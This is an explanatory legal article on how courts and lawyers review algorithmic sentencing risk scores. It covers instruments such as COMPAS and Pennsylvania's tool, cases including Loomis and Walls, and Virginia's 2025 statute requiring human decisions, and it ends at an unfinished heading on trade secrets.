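# Judicial and prosecutorial review of algorithmic sentencing recommendations

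## What an algorithmic sentencing recommendation is and who handles it

An algorithmic sentencing recommendation is a score, or a suggested type or length of sentence, that a formula or model produces for a court to use in sentencing. The most familiar example is the risk score, an estimate of how likely people with certain recorded traits, such as age and past convictions, are to offend again. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, the score usually reaches the judge in the presentence report, a background report on the defendant that a probation officer normally writes. The judge still sets the sentence, so judges and lawyers need a way to decide how far to rely on the recommendation in each case.

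The sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a statistical method for parole decisions in the 1920s, according to *Privatizing Sentencing*, a student Note of about 2019 in the *Columbia Law Review*. Statisticians tried again in the 1960s and 1970s with poor results, and some of their models classed up to 99 percent of the people studied as dangerous. Meanwhile, correctional staff and psychologists kept judging risk from unstructured interviews. Virginia's legislature called for a risk assessment tool for sentencing in 1994, and by 2014 about twenty states used some form of risk assessment in sentencing. Supporters hoped that judges would give low-risk defendants shorter terms, that a formula would be less biased than an individual judge, and that courts would learn what treatment a defendant needed.

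### Four kinds of output

A risk score attached to a presentence report is a forecast produced by a tool called a risk assessment instrument. It is usually a number with a risk band, a label (low, medium or high) that covers a range of numbers. The score does not specify what the judge should do in response.

A recommended disposition goes further and names a type of sentence, such as diversion from prison. The Virginia Code (2014) required the state's sentencing commission to build an instrument from a study of Virginia felons and determine whether 25 percent of those convicted of less serious felonies could go to alternative sanctions. Under the resulting scheme, a person convicted of larceny, fraud or a drug felony, whom the guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison, may score low enough for the form to recommend an alternative. The commission first set the cutoff score to meet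 the 25 percent policy target, so a recommendation meant that the defendant fell in the lowest-risk quarter of a group, not that anyone had judged the risk acceptable.

Some systems recommend a sentence length by comparing the case with earlier ones and suggesting a term close to what judges imposed then, without making any forecast. Malaysian, Chinese and Korean courts have worked with such software. Virginia's guidelines apply a similar idea through worksheets, with points that the state's sentencing commission derives from past sentences. Even a term that accurately reflects past sentencing can repeat whatever was wrong with it.

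Text from a general-purpose language model, a program that answers written questions on almost any subject, is harder to classify. If a lawyer or judge asks one for a suitable sentence, the reply may combine a risk estimate, a disposition and a term. The reply is not based on a fixed list of factors or a table of points, and usually no follow-up study of real defendants supports it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, excludes document generation, so its findings on risk scores do not carry over to this kind of text.

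### From interview and record to risk band

Instruments use two kinds of factors. The California Rules of Court's *Court use of risk/needs assessments at sentencing* (2025) defines static factors as those that treatment cannot change, such as age or criminal history, and dynamic factors, or needs, as those that it can. Drug use and employment are typical dynamic factors. The difference matters when checking the answers, because static factors mostly come from official records and dynamic factors mostly from an interview. Dynamic answers can also go out of date. For example, the employment answer should change if the defendant has found work since the interview.

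If an instrument covers both criminal history and personal circumstances, a probation officer obtains the defendant's criminal record and interviews the defendant about matters such as work, family and drug use. The officer then chooses an answer for each item on a form. Each answer carries points, which add up to the score.

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument does without the interview, which makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It took effect on 1 July 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk assessment* page. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, seven items go into the score, all from court and commission databases:

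- age
- gender
- number of prior convictions
- types of offence among those convictions
- type of the current offence
- whether there is more than one current conviction
- any juvenile adjudication (a finding of guilt in juvenile court) in the prior record

"Number of prior convictions" means the number of separate sets of charges that ended in a Pennsylvania conviction, so three convictions from one set of charges count once, and a conviction in Ohio does not count.

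The points come from a study that the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing described in its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019). The study followed 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 for three years. Staff first looked at each factor separately. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of reoffending while the others stay fixed. In the 2019 version, being male added one point on an 18-point scale; 35 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women had reoffended.

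Cut-offs sort total scores into risk bands. Under the Pennsylvania Code, a score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 11 is typical and 12 or more is high, and the bands hold roughly 18, 78 and 4 percent of people. In an earlier draft, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing had started the high band at 10, one standard deviation above the average score, which took in about 16 percent. The commission asked a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University for an outside review. The students thought the high-risk predictions were too inaccurate and proposed starting the band at 12. The commission first objected that a fixed statistical rule protected the cut-offs from political bargaining, but then agreed to the change.

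The percentage that goes with a score describes a group. Under the Pennsylvania Code, it comes from the proportion of people in the study samples who reoffended. A person counts as having reoffended if they are newly arrested in Pennsylvania within three years for any felony or misdemeanour and the arrest leads to a conviction. A minor theft counts as much as a robbery, and federal charges do not count.

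In many states the officer then puts the risk band in the presentence report. In its comment on the California Rules of Court, the advisory committee warns that a report that merely calls a defendant "high risk" may wrongly suggest great danger to the public. For example, a drug user may be at high risk of using drugs again but not of violence.

Pennsylvania went further and removed the risk label from the judge's form. The state bar association's delegates had voted unanimously to urge rejection of the instrument, and the association suggested that judges did not need to see the results. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, the form now carries the same note for low-risk and high-risk defendants, "Additional Information Recommended", which prompts the judge to consider ordering a presentence report or a fuller assessment.

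Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that most instruments in use around the world appear to rest on classical statistical methods. They could identify only one real application of advanced machine learning, in which a program works out from large amounts of data which traits go with an outcome. It was a decision aid at Pennsylvania's parole board. The earlier *Privatizing Sentencing* had linked the growth of risk assessment to machine learning. COMPAS, a commercial instrument whose owner publishes little about how it works, seems from outside reconstructions to behave much like a weighted sum. One possible reason for the simpler methods is that elaborate ones add little when the inputs are a few facts such as age, record and job status. Simpler methods help the reviewer, who can recalculate a score by hand from a points table if the owner discloses it.

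### Who acts at each stage

When an instrument relies on an interview, the probation officer's choice of answers determines the score before any lawyer sees it. But many defendants never get a full presentence report. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *VCSC Newsletter Spring 2022* (2022) reported that 40 to 45 percent of felony sentencings had one. Pennsylvania's commission found that judges ordered reports in less than a third of cases, and that the reports varied in quality and rarely covered the defendant's treatment needs. Without a report, a judge may have little to check the recommendation against.

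Before a sentencing hearing in Virginia, the defendant or the defence lawyer may give whoever prepares the guideline worksheet information on matters such as drug problems. If nobody provides it, the preparer may leave those items blank. At the hearing, the defence can dispute the answers and point out weaknesses in the instrument. Under the California Rules of Court, a judge who uses the results should consider any limits that counsel or the probation report has raised, such as secret weights, research suggesting unfair classification by race or gender, and the lack of testing on a relevant population.

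Prosecutors decide whether to cite the score in support of a proposed sentence. They also hold the charging papers and criminal record, so they are well placed to notice when an answer about past convictions is wrong.

The judge weighs the score along with the probation report, the evidence, and statements from counsel and any victim. Judges also have information that no database holds, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a defendant's remorse as an example. They add that fatigue and a defendant's demeanour can also sway a judge, though neither is very informative. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

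An appeal court looks mainly at whether the judge used the recommendation lawfully, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Appeals are more limited in Virginia, where failure to follow the statute's guideline procedure is not grounds for appeal (Code of Virginia, 2023), so the parties have to catch such failures at the sentencing hearing.

Sentencing commissions and scholars work outside the individual case, so their work helps a particular defendant only if someone presents it at the hearing. Commissions build instruments and set cut-offs. Both groups validate instruments, which means testing on real outcomes whether an instrument predicts what its makers claim for a stated population. They check how well the scores rank people (measured by AUC) and whether predicted rates match observed ones (calibration). Pennsylvania's commission had to hold public hearings where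 prosecutors, public defenders, police, judges and law teachers could testify. It also had to analyse sentencing patterns and racial impact after the instrument's first year, under the Pennsylvania Code.

### What punishment is for, and what the score adds

Courts punish for several purposes at once. Retribution is the punishment an offender deserves for the wrong done. Deterrence uses punishment to discourage the offender and other people from committing crimes. Rehabilitation aims to change the offender so that he stops offending. The *PCS Heinz Capstone Final Report* (2022) defines incapacitation as the state of being unable to offend against the general public while serving a sentence of incarceration. Sentencing law tends to mix these purposes. In a resolution, for instance, the Virginia Senate (2025) credited the state's guidelines with considering the seriousness of the offence, the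 dangerousness of the offender and the importance of deterrence.

A reoffending score bears most directly on incapacitation, because locking someone up prevents more crime if that person would otherwise have reoffended. Even for this purpose, a three-year reoffending rate does not show how long a person would need to stay in custody or how serious the new crime would be. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing tried to account for seriousness with a separate scale for crimes against a person. Slightly less than 5 percent of people went on to commit one, so the scale produced far too many false alarms, and the commission dropped it.

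A score based only on age and past convictions does not show what would help rehabilitate the defendant, but an assessment that includes dynamic factors may point to drug treatment or job training. According to the California Rules of Court, supervision in the community may work best for people with medium and high scores, so a high score is not a sign that treatment in the community will fail.

The score provides almost no information about deterrence. It estimates how often similar people reoffended, but not how this defendant or anyone else would respond to a longer sentence.

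A risk score has no bearing on retribution, which concerns what the defendant did and how blameworthy he was. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines, which the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing described as "based on retribution", sort cases into a grid by gravity of offence and prior record. The state's data show that every cell of the grid contained both high-risk and low-risk people, so defendants whom the guidelines treat as equally deserving of punishment can pose very different risks. Youth tends to raise a risk score, but many courts treat it as a reason for lesser blame.

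### The order of review

A person reviewing a recommendation has five questions to answer. Their order matters, because an accurate score is no help if the law forbids its intended use, and a well-tested instrument still gives a wrong result if the answers entered into it are wrong.

1. Does the law permit the court to use this recommendation for this decision?
2. Are the recorded answers about this defendant true and up to date?
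3. Has anyone shown that the tool works for people like this defendant, and for the outcome that the court cares about?
4. Does the recommendation fit the facts of the case and the sentencing factors, the considerations that the law tells the judge to weigh?
5. Has the judge recorded what part the recommendation played, and why?

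## What a court may use a recommendation for

A judge who receives a risk score first needs to know which decisions the law allows it to influence, and states differ considerably on this. According to the survey of state law in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Kentucky judges had to consider risk assessment results, and Oklahoma required an assessment before a defendant could qualify for punishment in the community. West Virginia left the choice to each judge. A duty to consider a score does not settle what the judge may do with it, which was the question in Loomis's case.

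### The Loomis decision

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences because they believed he was the driver in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the state dismissed the other three charges but had them "read in". The judge could therefore consider them at sentencing, but could not exceed the maximum of seventeen and a half years for the two convictions.

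The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis from one to ten on his risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. He scored high on all three. The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should be sent to jail or prison.

The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and so did the judge. The judge told Loomis that he was ruling out probation because the crime was serious, and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment tools all suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement followed by five years under supervision.

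Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, making three arguments that the use of the scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty. The trial judge refused, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

Loomis's first argument concerned accuracy. A defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, which includes a right to check the presentence report. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats the tool's weights as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how his answers had become a score. The court replied that he and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions and answers, mostly about his record (twelve arrests, for example), and he could dispute any of them or offer other evidence that the scores were wrong. This is a good reply about the answers, but a defendant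 in Loomis's position cannot tell whether correct answers have been weighted badly. The court dealt with that problem by requiring written warnings, and did not order Northpointe to disclose anything.

Loomis also argued that using a group-based score violated his right to an individualised sentence. The court agreed that the scores describe groups. It repeated the state corrections department's example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, who will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. Guidance for corrections staff predicts that they will disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. The court nevertheless held that a score, considered with other facts, helps to individualise the sentence by giving the judge fuller information. If the score alone determined the sentence, the due process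 objection would be much stronger.

The last argument was about gender, and the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Loomis believed that being male counted as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS scored men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not settle this dispute. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. It also found that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender. Loomis did not bring a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the US Constitution that restricts unequal treatment by the state, so another defendant could still do so.

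Having rejected all three arguments, the court set out what a COMPAS score is for. A judge may treat it as one relevant factor in:

- diverting a low-risk defendant who would otherwise go to prison
- assessing whether a defendant can be supervised safely and effectively in the community
- setting the terms of probation or supervision, and the response if the defendant violates them

A judge may not use the score to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe the sentence should be. The judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely, but it may not be the determinative factor. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

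Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits. It must also carry five cautions. (An earlier passage of the opinion has four, all about accuracy, but the final list is longer.)

- The owner has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
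- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it on a Wisconsin population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections staff with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected the list to change with the evidence, so a lawyer should check whether a given report carries the current version.

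A comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, argued that the warnings were unlikely to do much. A judge learns from them that studies have raised questions, but not which studies or how serious the problem is, and so has no idea how far to discount the score. The comment favored excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more research was available. The opinion lends this criticism some support. The justices wrote in a footnote that they were not in a position to evaluate the scientific reliability of the research, and a trial judge with a full day of hearings is unlikely to be in a better one.

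### Indiana, California and the Model Penal Code

Six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court had set a similar limit but viewed the tools more favorably. Malenchik, who was about twenty, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His presentence report gave him a high-risk score of 41 on the LSI-R, which covers ten areas from criminal history to leisure and companions. The trial judge mentioned the score twice while imposing a six-year sentence, with two years suspended to probation.

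The Indiana court held that a score is neither an aggravating circumstance, which justifies a heavier sentence, nor a mitigating one, which justifies a lighter sentence. Judges may not use the score to set the overall length of a sentence. They may, and if possible should, consider it when deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, what a probation programme should contain and whether to send the defendant to a treatment facility. The court relied on the manual for the LSI-R, which says the instrument was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

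Malenchik had objected that a judge should give no weight to a person's family troubles, economic status or social circumstances. The court answered that every presentence report already includes such facts under Indiana law. That shows that judges may know about a defendant's poverty, but it doesn't answer the stronger part of his objection, that a formula should not add points for it.

The rule applies to favourable scores too. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State* (excerpted in Indiana Office of Court Services, 2010), the same court found no error when a trial judge disregarded the defendant's LSI-R score. An Indiana defendant can therefore cite a low score when asking for a suspended sentence, but cannot insist that the judge count it as mitigation.

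California adopted its standard on risk assessments in 2018 and followed Wisconsin closely. Under the California Rules of Court, judges should not use the results to determine whether to incarcerate a defendant or how severe the sentence should be, but may consider them when deciding whether the defendant can be supervised safely and on what terms. California also added two provisions. If a defendant is presumptively ineligible for probation, the judge may consider the results in deciding whether the defendant has overcome that presumption. If a statute rules out supervision altogether, the judge should not consider the results. A California lawyer therefore needs to establish the defendant's eligibility before arguing about the score.

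The Model Penal Code: Sentencing goes further than any of these. It is a set of model laws that the American Law Institute, a private law-reform body, approved in 2017 and recommends to state legislatures. None of it is binding unless a state enacts it. Its provision on risk was section 6B.09 in a 2011 draft, and the matching provision in the final table of contents appears to be section 9.08, on evidence-based sentencing, treatment needs and risk of reoffending.

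The Code permits incarceration on only two grounds, the seriousness of the offence and the need to incapacitate a dangerous offender, as its two lead drafters explain in *Model Penal Code* (Reitz and Klingele, 2019). A judge may not imprison someone, or lengthen a prison term, to deter other people. The drafters left deterrence out partly because a judge in a particular case has no trustworthy evidence that a harsher sentence will reduce crime elsewhere. Without deterrence as a ground, the offender's dangerousness must justify any prison term that the offence does not.

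The Code also requires some reasonable basis for believing that a sentence will achieve its practical aim. A judge needs more than intuition that a defendant will be dangerous to impose a longer term, and a well-tested risk score is an obvious source of evidence. Under Section 9.08, a judge may also go below a mandatory minimum, the shortest term that a statute allows for the offence, if an assessment identifies the defendant as unusually unlikely to reoffend.

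Under this scheme, risk can affect both whether someone goes to prison and for how long. The main protection against excess is a ban on disproportionate sentences. Appeal courts could reduce any sentence they judged too severe, including one required by statute. A second protection concerns the tool's quality. McGarraugh (2013), in *Up or Out*, defended the 2011 draft but thought it should include statutory criteria for deciding when an instrument is "sufficiently reliable". Without them, each court would have to set its own standard.

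### Whether supervision and incarceration are separate questions

In Wisconsin and California, a score may help to show whether a defendant can be supervised safely in the community, but it may not determine whether he goes to prison. In Loomis's case, answering the first question also answered the second, because the judge gave the scores as one of his reasons for ruling out probation, and without probation Loomis would go to prison. The judge's explanation does not distinguish between finding that Loomis was unsafe to supervise and deciding to imprison him.

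Critics doubt that the line between permitted and prohibited uses restrains anyone. *Punishing Risk* (2018) argues that the tools' creators explicitly warned against using them to decide whether to incarcerate someone or for how long, but that supporters, including the American Law Institute, recommend those uses anyway. David Thompson, a defence expert, similarly testified after Loomis's sentencing that judges should not use COMPAS for decisions about incarceration because it was not designed for them. The court's own list of permitted uses also supports the critics, because it includes diverting prison-bound defendants, which is a decision about incarceration. So is suspending a sentence, which the opinion mentions as part of the same use.

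The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered by looking at how much weight the trial judge had given the scores. At a later hearing, the judge said that they had only reinforced his view of the other factors and that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the scores had not been "determinative" of incarceration, sentence severity or supervision.

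A lawyer could read State v. Loomis as a complete ban on using a risk score to choose prison, or only as a ban on making the score the deciding factor. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court set out its limits, it barred any use of the score to determine incarceration or the severity of the sentence. It set a looser test for supervision, where the score may count but may not be determinative. But when it turned to Loomis's own case, it applied the looser test to all three questions. The second reading fits the outcome better, because the court upheld the sentence even though the judge had named the scores among his reasons.

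The other difficulty is that nobody could test the judge's assurance that the scores had made no difference, which he gave when the sentence he had imposed was under attack. Either there was little point in consulting the scores, or they helped to send Loomis to prison.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, in the sense of depending on it. She thought the trial judge had mentioned the score only in passing. Her distinction is hard to apply when a judge gives several reasons for a decision without ranking them.

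The comment attached to California's standard defends the line better, because it puts the decisions in order. The judge first considers whether to place the person on supervision, and the results may help with that decision. If the person is ineligible for probation, or the judge has otherwise decided against it, the results should play no part in setting the period of incarceration. A score can therefore influence whether someone goes to prison, but should not affect the length of the term. This limit is workable because a judge who has decided on prison can choose the term from the offence and the record without looking at the score again.

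California also treats suitability for supervision as a different matter from risk, so a judge who refuses probation should be able to point to something beyond the score, such as how the defendant behaved on supervision before. Loomis's COMPAS report recorded that he had been returned to custody at least five times while on parole and had four new charges or arrests while on probation. Those facts were a more direct reason to refuse probation than the score. They were also among the questions and answers attached to the score, so the judge may have counted the same history twice. The Indiana Supreme Court saw no problem with such overlap, because several pieces of sentencing evidence often show the same thing. That is reasonable as long as the judge notices the overlap and doesn't mistake the score for independent confirmation.

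The line is easiest to defend when the score can only help the defendant. If the judge has already settled on prison because of the offence and the record, and only then asks whether a low score justifies an alternative, no one goes to prison because of the score. Virginia's diversion scheme for less serious felonies works roughly this way. But Wisconsin's second permitted use can also count against the defendant, as it did in Loomis's case.

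A reviewer should treat sentence length and probation differently. If a judge in one of these states cites the score as a reason for a longer sentence, the reviewer has a clear ground for objection. If the judge cites it as a reason to refuse probation, the reviewer should check whether the judge's other reasons would justify the refusal on their own.

### Whether risk should affect punishment at all

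Some scholars reject the use of risk at sentencing on principle, however well a tool performs. Desert theorists hold that punishment should match a person's blame for what he did. Robinson (2020), in *Mitigations*, read the 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code as giving desert clear dominance over other aims, with sentences in proportion to the gravity of the offence, the harm to victims and the offender's blameworthiness. Suppose two men, one aged 22 and the other 50, commit the same burglary with the same record and the same state of mind. The younger man is more likely to offend again, but on a strict desert view they should receive the same sentence, because a longer term for the younger man would punish him for his age.

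The law professor Sonja Starr objects to these assessments on grounds of equality. In a 2014 article that the *State v. Loomis* comment quotes, she wrote that they disguise "overt discrimination based on demographics and socioeconomic status". She pointed out that if an instrument includes gender, a man will always score higher than an otherwise identical woman. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, warned the same year that basing sentences on a defendant's education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood could undermine individualised justice.

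Starr's objection applies even to a perfectly calibrated score, which would still lead to longer sentences for some people because of who they are. The Wisconsin court's answer that including gender makes the score more accurate therefore does not address her objection.

John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, who study risk assessment, take a middle position. In a passage that the Wisconsin court quoted, they accept that risk plays no role in a sentence based solely on blame, and that nobody should serve more time because of their risk than "they morally deserve". This leaves room to consider risk within the limits of what an offender deserves. That is usually justified on the grounds that desert rarely determines an exact sentence. It may rule out a fine for murder or ten years for shoplifting, but it cannot settle whether a sentence should be eighteen months or twenty, so a judge might use risk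 to choose between them.

The size of this concession depends on how wide the range is. For Malenchik's stolen-property offence, Indiana law allowed a sentence of six months to three years, before the addition for habitual offenders. If every term in that range is deserved, a court could use risk to give one defendant a sentence six times as long as another's without breaking Monahan and Skeem's rule. Desert theorists can reasonably object that such a wide range hardly limits the sentence. The middle position is much more persuasive if the range is narrow.

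Slobogin (2024), another supporter, puts more emphasis on results. He argues that risk assessment could, in theory, mean fewer people in jail and prison, shorter terms for low-risk offenders and better use of treatment resources, while still protecting the public from the most dangerous. He thinks states cannot get the full benefit unless they dramatically change determinate sentencing, in which the judge's sentence largely fixes the time served and a parole board has little or no say. If the law ties the term closely to the offence, a low risk score can do little to shorten it.

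Reitz and Klingele also want judges to use risk information, but they favour determinate sentencing. They argue that parole boards grew more severe from the 1980s to the 2000s as political pressure increased, and that prison populations grew less on average in states that had abolished the boards' power to release prisoners. Supporters of risk assessment disagree about which sentencing system it should be used in, which is a reason for caution about any promise that the tools alone will reduce imprisonment.

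The supporters' best argument is that judges have always considered whether a defendant is dangerous, and would go back to their own impressions if courts banned the instruments. The Harvard comment, though critical, acknowledges that sentences used to depend on a judge's intuition and that an unspoken prediction could make them harsher. The argument is a strong reply to people who dislike the tools but accept that a sentence may protect the public. It has no force against people who believe a sentence should depend only on what the defendant deserves, because they would have judges disregard dangerousness however it was estimated.

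Some supporters would use risk only to reduce sentences, as the Model Penal Code does in its exception to mandatory minimums. But reducing one person's sentence leaves another worse off by comparison. If the two burglars faced the same mandatory minimum and only the 50-year-old got below it, the 22-year-old would serve longer because of his score. A supporter can reply that he serves no more than the statute already required. That reply works only if the minimum was fair to begin with, and the Code's drafters, who want to abolish mandatory prison terms, do not believe it usually is.

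Few judges will settle this argument before sentencing someone, but a lawyer can ask the judge which purpose the score is meant to serve and object if the answer is anything other than public protection or treatment.

### Virginia's 2025 statute

Virginia's legislature made a rule about who decides, rather than listing proper and improper uses. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) covers "any machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. Machine-learning models are one of the examples in the definition. An ordinary points-based instrument also seems to fall within it if software calculates the score, as does a language model that suggests a sentence. The definition may cover a worksheet that an officer adds up by hand, since a fixed set of scoring steps is an algorithm. But a court could decide that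 "machine-based" applies to both "system" and "algorithm", which would exclude paper forms.

The statute requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about detention before trial, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. It forbids making any of these decisions without the involvement of a human decision-maker. The use of a tool's recommendation is also subject to any challenge or objection "permitted by law". This provision prevents anyone from arguing that a recommendation is immune from existing grounds of objection because a computer produced it, but it creates no new ones.

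As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) was stricter. It required a qualified person to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it in a decision, and no sentencing decision could rely solely on a recommendation without documented human oversight. The documents had to include the recommendation and the reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. Such a record would have been very useful to a defence lawyer on appeal.

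The House removed the documentation provision. According to a summary from VPAP (2025), a website that tracks Virginia politics, the House version let a recommendation inform a decision but not be its sole basis, and required a human to make the final decision. The text that both chambers sent to the governor, the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), still barred any decision made "solely on the basis of" a recommendation.

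Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill with amendments. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services described part of the change as clarifying language about a human decision-maker. The final law does not contain the word "solely". The House accepted the amendments 96 to 0 (BillSponsor, *Virginia House Bill 1642*, 2025), and the law took effect on 1 July 2025 (The JCR, *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*, 2025).

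The difference would matter if a judge adopted a recommendation and looked at nothing else. That would clearly have violated the earlier text. Under the law in force, a prosecutor could argue that a human was involved because the judge signed the order. The defence's best reply is that the statute also requires the judge to make the decision, and that a judge who only copies a number has not made one. This argument is respectable, but weaker than the one the defence would have had under the earlier text. The statute also does not require the judge to explain what part the recommendation played, while Wisconsin's rule comes close to requiring it.

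Virginia's rule covers parole as well as sentencing, although a person has far less chance to contest a score at a parole hearing. McGarraugh compared the two stages in states where parole boards decide on release. A defendant facing prison has a constitutional right to a lawyer at sentencing, where the evidence must meet a minimum standard of reliability, but a prisoner has no such right to a lawyer before a parole board. Some states, such as Colorado and Connecticut, required boards to consider a statistical risk assessment, while Georgia kept the board's documents confidential even from the prisoner. Boards often do not have to give reasons for their decisions. McGarraugh concluded that statistical risk assessment was acceptable at sentencing but not at parole, nearly the reverse of what Northpointe intended when it designed COMPAS.

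## Obtaining the assessment and checking its answers

If the law allows the court to use a score for the decision, the reviewer next has to check whether the answers behind the score are true. The cover page of an assessment may give only a total, a risk band and subtotals for headings such as criminal history, which are little help in finding a mistake. A subtotal of seven for criminal history, for example, does not show which convictions the probation officer counted.

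### What to ask for

The defence should ask the probation office for:

- the questions, with the manual's definition of each item
- the recorded answers
- the points for each answer
- the cut-offs between risk bands
- the name and version of the instrument, and which of its scales the officer used
- the scorer's notes, including the source of each answer

The definitions matter because instruments count the same history differently. Pennsylvania's instrument counts past convictions. COMPAS counts arrests, according to a Northpointe statement discussed in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). An arrest that led to no conviction could therefore be a correct entry for COMPAS but a mistake for Pennsylvania's instrument.

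Some instruments need a comparison group as well as cut-offs. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) explains that COMPAS converts a raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. The same raw score could therefore give a different final number in another place. Jurisdictions can also choose the wrong scale. The same paper reports that Broward County, Florida, used a score meant for parole decisions to decide on release before trial.

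The probation office may reply that only the company has the points, but Northpointe has said that every agency using its instruments "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes" and guidelines. Rudin and colleagues point out that "agency" does not include the person being scored, but the statement still gives a defence lawyer good grounds for pressing the probation office instead of writing to the company.

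In *AI Across the Criminal Justice System*, MacKenzie and the prosecutor David Wallace (2026) treat such requests as part of competent defence work. They include source code and technical documents among the things to ask for, and suggest that courts consider appointing experts for defendants who cannot afford them. If the tool is a simple points table, a lawyer can redo the sum by hand, so source code is rarely the place to start.

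### The right to see the whole assessment

The constitutional argument starts from *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence. The trial judge had relied partly on a confidential section of the presentence report that the defence never saw. Three justices concluded that this denied Gardner due process, because he had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information. The Supreme Court noted that the judge's findings included no reason for withholding the section other than customary practice. The section was also missing from the record on which Florida's highest court upheld the sentence.

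*Gardner* is a limited precedent for non-capital cases because only three justices joined that opinion, and they relied partly on the special severity of the death penalty. A lawyer in a burglary case therefore needs to cite state law as well.

Kansas case law is more useful. The Kansas Supreme Court held in *State v. Easterling* (2009) that a sentencing court must satisfy itself that the information it uses is reliable and accurate. The defendant must also have an "effective opportunity to rebut the allegations likely to affect the sentence". The Kansas Court of Appeals applied that rule to a risk assessment in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017).

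Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat. Kansas's guidelines called for probation but left open who would supervise him. State law reserved the community corrections programme for people rated moderate risk or higher on the LSI-R, and Walls's assessment rated him high risk. His lawyer objected that he had no violent history, no alcohol or drug problem and only nonviolent misdemeanours on his record.

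Walls's lawyer asked for the completed LSI-R and received only the cover page, which had numbers under general headings. He then asked for the full assessment, with the questions, the answers and the score for each item. State law required the judge to share a "diagnostic report". The prosecution opposed the request, arguing that the assessment was not one and that the cover page would be enough even if it were. The judge refused the request, reasoning that "diagnosis" is a medical term and a court services officer is not a medical provider. He placed Walls on probation under community corrections, with a seven-month prison term to serve if probation were revoked.

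The Kansas Court of Appeals found two errors. The first concerned the statute, which required the judge to give counsel the presentence report. Under a Kansas Supreme Court rule, officers had to complete the LSI-R either as part of the presentence investigation or within 45 days after probation began. They had assessed Walls before sentencing, so his LSI-R was part of the presentence report, and counsel was entitled to all of it. The court added that the phrase "diagnostic reports" would cover the assessment anyway, because the phrase ended a list that included presentence reports and so could not refer only to medical documents.

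The second error was a violation of due process. The judge could not order community corrections without a qualifying LSI-R score, so the law required him to rely on the assessment. By withholding it, he denied Walls the chance to challenge its accuracy. The court vacated the sentence and ordered a new hearing, with access to the complete assessment beforehand.

This reasoning is better read as covering optional scores as well as those the law requires a judge to use, because the *Easterling* rule covers any allegation likely to affect the sentence. The prosecution in another case could try to limit the reasoning to required scores. But if a judge mentions an optional score while explaining a sentence, it is hard to argue that the score was unlikely to matter.

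The court excluded proprietary material from its order, noting that Walls had not requested any, but did not define the term. The order expressly covered questions, answers and numeric scores, so a publisher could hardly withhold those as proprietary. It is less clear whether a publisher could withhold the manual and the research behind the points. Still, Walls was entitled to more than the questions and answers that the Wisconsin court had considered enough for Loomis. The opinion is unpublished and so weaker as precedent, but a lawyer can cite its reasoning where court rules allow.

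Kansas now has a clearer statute on access, the Kansas Legislature's *Presentence investigation report* (2023), which closes risk and needs assessments to the public but opens them to the parties. The presentence report must also give the source of information for each prior conviction, and the officer must attach any court records he or she obtained. Lawyers elsewhere can likewise ask the officer to name a source for every conviction that added points.

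### When the owner claims a trade secret

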